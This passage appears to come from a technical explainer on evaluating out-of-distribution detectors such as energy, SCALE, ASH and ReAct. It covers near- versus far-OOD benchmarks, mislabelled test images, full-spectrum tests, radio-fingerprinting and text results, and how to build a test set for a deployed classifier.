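Wherever a method improves far-OOD detection, it improves near-OOD detection less or not at all. On CIFAR-100, all of ASH-S's average improvement comes from the far-OOD sets. On ImageNet, SCALE seems to keep most of its gain on near-OOD data, but that data also leaves far more room for improvement. SCALE corrects a net two-thirds or so of the far-OOD pairs that energy misranks, but only about a fifth of the near-OOD pairs.

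Averages can hide a method's losses on near-OOD datasets. Zhang and colleagues point out that most OOD sets in earlier papers are far-OOD. Even OpenOOD's six sets for CIFAR include four far-OOD sets and only two near-OOD sets, so a plain average gives the far group twice the weight. A method that gains three points on each far-OOD set and loses three on each near-OOD set would show an average gain of one point.

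Results on the far-OOD datasets are also mixed. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, ODIN's AUROC was 4.6 points higher than energy's on handwritten digits (MNIST) and 7.5 points lower on house numbers (SVHN). The average far-OOD difference was half a point, much smaller than either of these.

The labels "near" and "far" also don't reliably indicate difficulty. On CIFAR-100, the energy score does slightly worse on the far-OOD sets (79.8%) than on the near-OOD sets (80.9%). On ImageNet, the near-OOD sets are harder, but this is partly by definition, because Zhang and colleagues chose them for their difficulty.

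### Test images that are mislabelled or easy to spot

Mislabelled images in an OOD test set distort some performance measures more than others. In a set where 10% of the images actually show ID objects, a perfect detector would score that 10% like other ID images.

| Measure | On a clean set | With 10% ID images |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 100% | 95% |
| FPR95, ID as the positive class | 0% | 9.5% |
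| FPR95, OOD as the positive class | 0% | 50% |

The last figure is so high because the genuine OOD images make up only 90% of the set. To flag 95% of the set, the detector must also flag half of the mislabelled images, and at that threshold it flags half of all ID images. With 5% contamination or less, the same perfect detector would still have an FPR95 of 0%.

Contamination can raise the worse detector's AUROC relative to the better one's, because mislabelled images are often unusual, for example with the known object small or in the background. If a detector wrongly rejects unusual ID images, its rejections of these mislabelled images count as correct. If every detector treated the mislabelled images as ordinary ID images, contamination would shrink the AUROC differences between methods without changing their order.

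Checking images by hand is the obvious remedy. For the CIFAR tests, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 overlapping images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365. For the ImageNet tests, they included NINCO, a set of 5,879 images that Bitterwolf and colleagues selected by hand in 2023.

Results on NINCO, a cleaner test set, give some idea of which gains persist. With the ImageNet ResNet-50, energy had an AUROC of 79.70% on NINCO, compared with 85.27% for SCALE, 84.41% for ASH-S, 82.50% for RAS, 81.73% for ReAct and 77.77% for ODIN. SCALE and ASH-S therefore keep much of their gain over energy, while ReAct's shrinks to two points and ODIN's disappears. However, NINCO is also a near-OOD set, so cleaner images may not be the only reason the gains are smaller.

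A gain over the energy score may also only compensate for energy performing poorly on that model. On ViT-B/16, RAS raised energy's AUROC on NINCO from 66.02% to 79.43%, but plain MSP reached 78.11%, and GEN with unmodified activations reached 82.51%.

Resized images cause the opposite problem, because their artifacts can make detection too easy. ODIN's best CIFAR results included several on resized datasets. In OpenOOD v1.5, which leaves such datasets out, ODIN does worse than MSP on far-OOD data for CIFAR-10. The network and tuning also changed, so artifacts may explain only part of the difference.

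### Familiar classes under changed conditions

The tests so far use ID images much like the training images. In practice a camera gets dirty or the light changes, and a dog in fog is still a dog. The full-spectrum test in OpenOOD v1.5 therefore counts such images as ID. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues added three groups of altered images:

- 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, spread over 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five strengths
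- ImageNet-R, which shows 200 of the classes in other styles, such as drawings
- ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of photographs of the same 1,000 classes

The OOD sets stay the same. The next table gives AUROC in percent with a ResNet-50, first in the standard test and then in the full-spectrum test.

| Method | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0 → 60.8 | 85.2 → 72.3 |
| Energy | 75.9 → 56.6 | 89.5 → 73.4 |
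| ODIN | 74.8 → 57.4 | 89.5 → 75.6 |
| ReAct | 77.4 → 59.9 | 93.7 → 82.8 |
| ASH | 78.2 → 60.5 | 95.7 → 86.7 |
| RAS | 76.8 → 57.3 | 93.1 → 78.9 |
| GradNorm | 73.0 → 62.7 | 90.3 → 83.5 |

Every method gets much worse. ASH and ReAct keep a large lead over MSP on far-OOD data but lose it on near-OOD data. GradNorm did poorly in the standard near-OOD test but is now the best of the seven methods on near-OOD data. On ImageNet-200, energy, ODIN, ReAct and RAS all fall below 50% on SSB-hard, so an unfamiliar class usually gets a higher score than a familiar one.

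The likely reason is that a corrupted image produces weaker evidence for its class, much as an unfamiliar object does. We can't tell from a single score which of the two caused the weaker evidence.

It's debatable how much of this drop counts as failure. On the combined ID images, the ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 76.18% to 54.35%. The test penalises a detector for flagging a photo of a dog in fog even if the classifier labels it a wolf, though many users would want that warning. Anyone who wants to catch unreliable predictions should therefore also report results separately for correctly and incorrectly classified images.

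Training with altered images helps somewhat. AugMix raised MSP's near-OOD AUROC in the full-spectrum test from 60.8% to 63.1%. The gain was much larger for SHE, which compares an input's activations with a stored pattern for the predicted class. Its AUROC rose from 61.2% to 69.7%.

### Radio signals and text

Almost all of this evidence comes from photographs, but the methods need only a classifier with a final linear layer. *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting* (Mondal and Sundaramoorthi, 2026) applied them to radio transmitters. Small hardware imperfections leave traces in a transmitter's signal, so a classifier can learn to recognise individual devices. A security system also needs to detect devices that were not in its training data.

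The data were recordings of four base stations in Salt Lake City, made on two days. A one-dimensional ResNet-18 learned to classify short pieces of signal from three of the stations into six classes, one for each station on each day. The fourth station served as OOD data. The experiment compared ReAct, VRA and PLF, a more flexible piecewise linear function with seven parameters, all with the energy score. The table gives AUROC in percent for detectors tuned without any recordings from the fourth station.

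| Method | Fourth station, day 1 | Fourth station, day 2 | Both days pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 93.1 | 49.7 | 85.8 |
| VRA | 95.0 | 69.6 | 90.7 |
| PLF | 93.2 | 75.8 | 90.2 |

The same unknown transmitter is easy to detect on day 1 but hard on day 2, when ReAct does no better than chance. This difference is mostly hidden in the pooled figures because day 1 supplied about five times as many pieces of signal. If both days counted equally, PLF would average 84.5% and VRA 82.3%, the reverse of their order in the pooled figures.

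Mondal and Sundaramoorthi don't report the energy score with unmodified activations, so the experiment can't show how much the three methods add to it. The experiment is also small, with only one unknown station.

They treat changed conditions differently from the full-spectrum test. They want the detector to flag a known transmitter's signal if it varies in a way absent from the training data, because the classifier's answer may be unreliable. This is reasonable in a security system, where a false alarm may do less harm than a wrong identification.

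Li and colleagues tested softmax- and logit-based scores on text. Their classifier, a BART language model, decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and has 96.3% accuracy on its original dataset, Multi-NLI. The threshold that accepted 95% of ID examples also accepted more than 95% of examples from SNLI and 92% from QNLI. Accepting the SNLI examples may be correct, because SNLI poses the same three-way question about different sentences. The QNLI result is better evidence of failure, because QNLI poses a different question, whether a sentence contains the answer to a given question.

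### Do the scores measure the right thing?

Li and colleagues argue that logits only help to choose between the known classes, and that activations indicate only whether an input looks unusual in terms of the features the classifier learned. If they are right, these limits explain many of these failures, and a better clipping percentile or a new scaling factor can't remove them.

Training a linear classifier on activations from both ID and OOD images, with the correct labels, gives an estimate of how much information the activations hold. A real detector never has such labels, but even this "oracle" could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of unfamiliar classes. The error was still over 5% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data.

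They overstate slightly when they call this error irreducible for any feature-based method, because a linear classifier can miss a curved boundary and earlier layers may contain information that the penultimate layer has lost. The oracle result is still strong evidence that much of the error on difficult data comes from the network rather than the score.

The most helpful directions in activation space are also hard to find without knowing the OOD data. When Li and colleagues used OOD images to select them, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped most on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

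Modelling the ID data directly doesn't avoid the problem. Li and colleagues illustrate this with ID values drawn from a normal distribution centred at 0 and OOD values from one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ID data assigns its highest density to 0 and equal density to −2 and 2. Ranking values by that density gives an AUROC of about 86%. Treating larger values as more likely OOD gives 92%, because −2 is much more likely under the ID distribution than under the OOD one, but this rule requires knowing which side the OOD values lie on.

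Adding an "anything else" class has the same weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then flagged bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as unfamiliar, but it did not flag hamsters and mice.

A score can be useful without measuring exactly the right quantity, just as a smoke alarm is useful though it detects particles rather than fire. With the ImageNet ResNet-50, SCALE caught 95% of the iNaturalist images while flagging only 9.5% of ID images, with almost no extra computation. Li and colleagues accept that these methods sometimes give reasonable results on benchmarks. Their argument does rule out a general guarantee, since a good result on plants and animals is weak evidence about the next kind of unfamiliar input. But a user can establish whether the score works on the inputs that a particular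 system is likely to receive.

### Building a test set for one's own system

The first step is to decide what the detector should do with each kind of input, for example when it is used with a camera that identifies 20 bird species at a garden feeder.

| Group | Examples | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ID | The 20 species on a clear day | Accept |
| Changed conditions | The same species in fog, at dusk or through a dirty lens | Accept, if the classifier is still accurate |
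| Near-OOD | Other small birds | Flag |
| Far-OOD | Squirrels, cats, hands | Flag |
| Faults | An empty feeder, a covered lens | Flag |

The images should come from the actual camera where possible. If some come from the internet, they need the same cropping, resizing and compression as the rest. Passing some ID images through the same steps as the internet images can reveal artifacts. If their scores drop sharply, the detector is partly responding to the processing.

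Someone should look through the OOD images and remove any that show one of the 20 species, even in the background. If there are too many to check, a random sample of 200 gives a rough estimate of the share that do. The images that the detector scores highest are also worth checking, but removing only those would make the detector look better than it is.

Near-OOD images are often the hardest to collect. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi avoided the need for outside data by training extra copies of their classifier, each with two of the six classes left out, and using the missing classes as OOD data for tuning. In the pooled test, ReAct's AUROC was less than two points lower when tuned this way than when tuned on real recordings of the unknown station, and PLF's was at most about three points lower. Training the copies takes time, and they may not behave exactly like the deployed network, so this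 method works better for choosing settings than for a final test.

The threshold should come from separate ID images, as described earlier. The most useful result is then the share of each group that the detector accepts. Pooling the groups would let the easier ones dominate, as the easier day did in the radio recordings. With 300 images and a true acceptance rate of 30%, the measured rate will usually fall between about 25% and 35%, so a two-point difference between methods tested on separate samples of that size could easily be due to chance.

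Images taken seconds apart are nearly identical, so each extra one adds little information. It's better to collect images over several days, seasons and cameras, and to keep at least one day or camera out of all tuning. If the detector does much worse on the held-out images, the earlier results were too optimistic for a new location.
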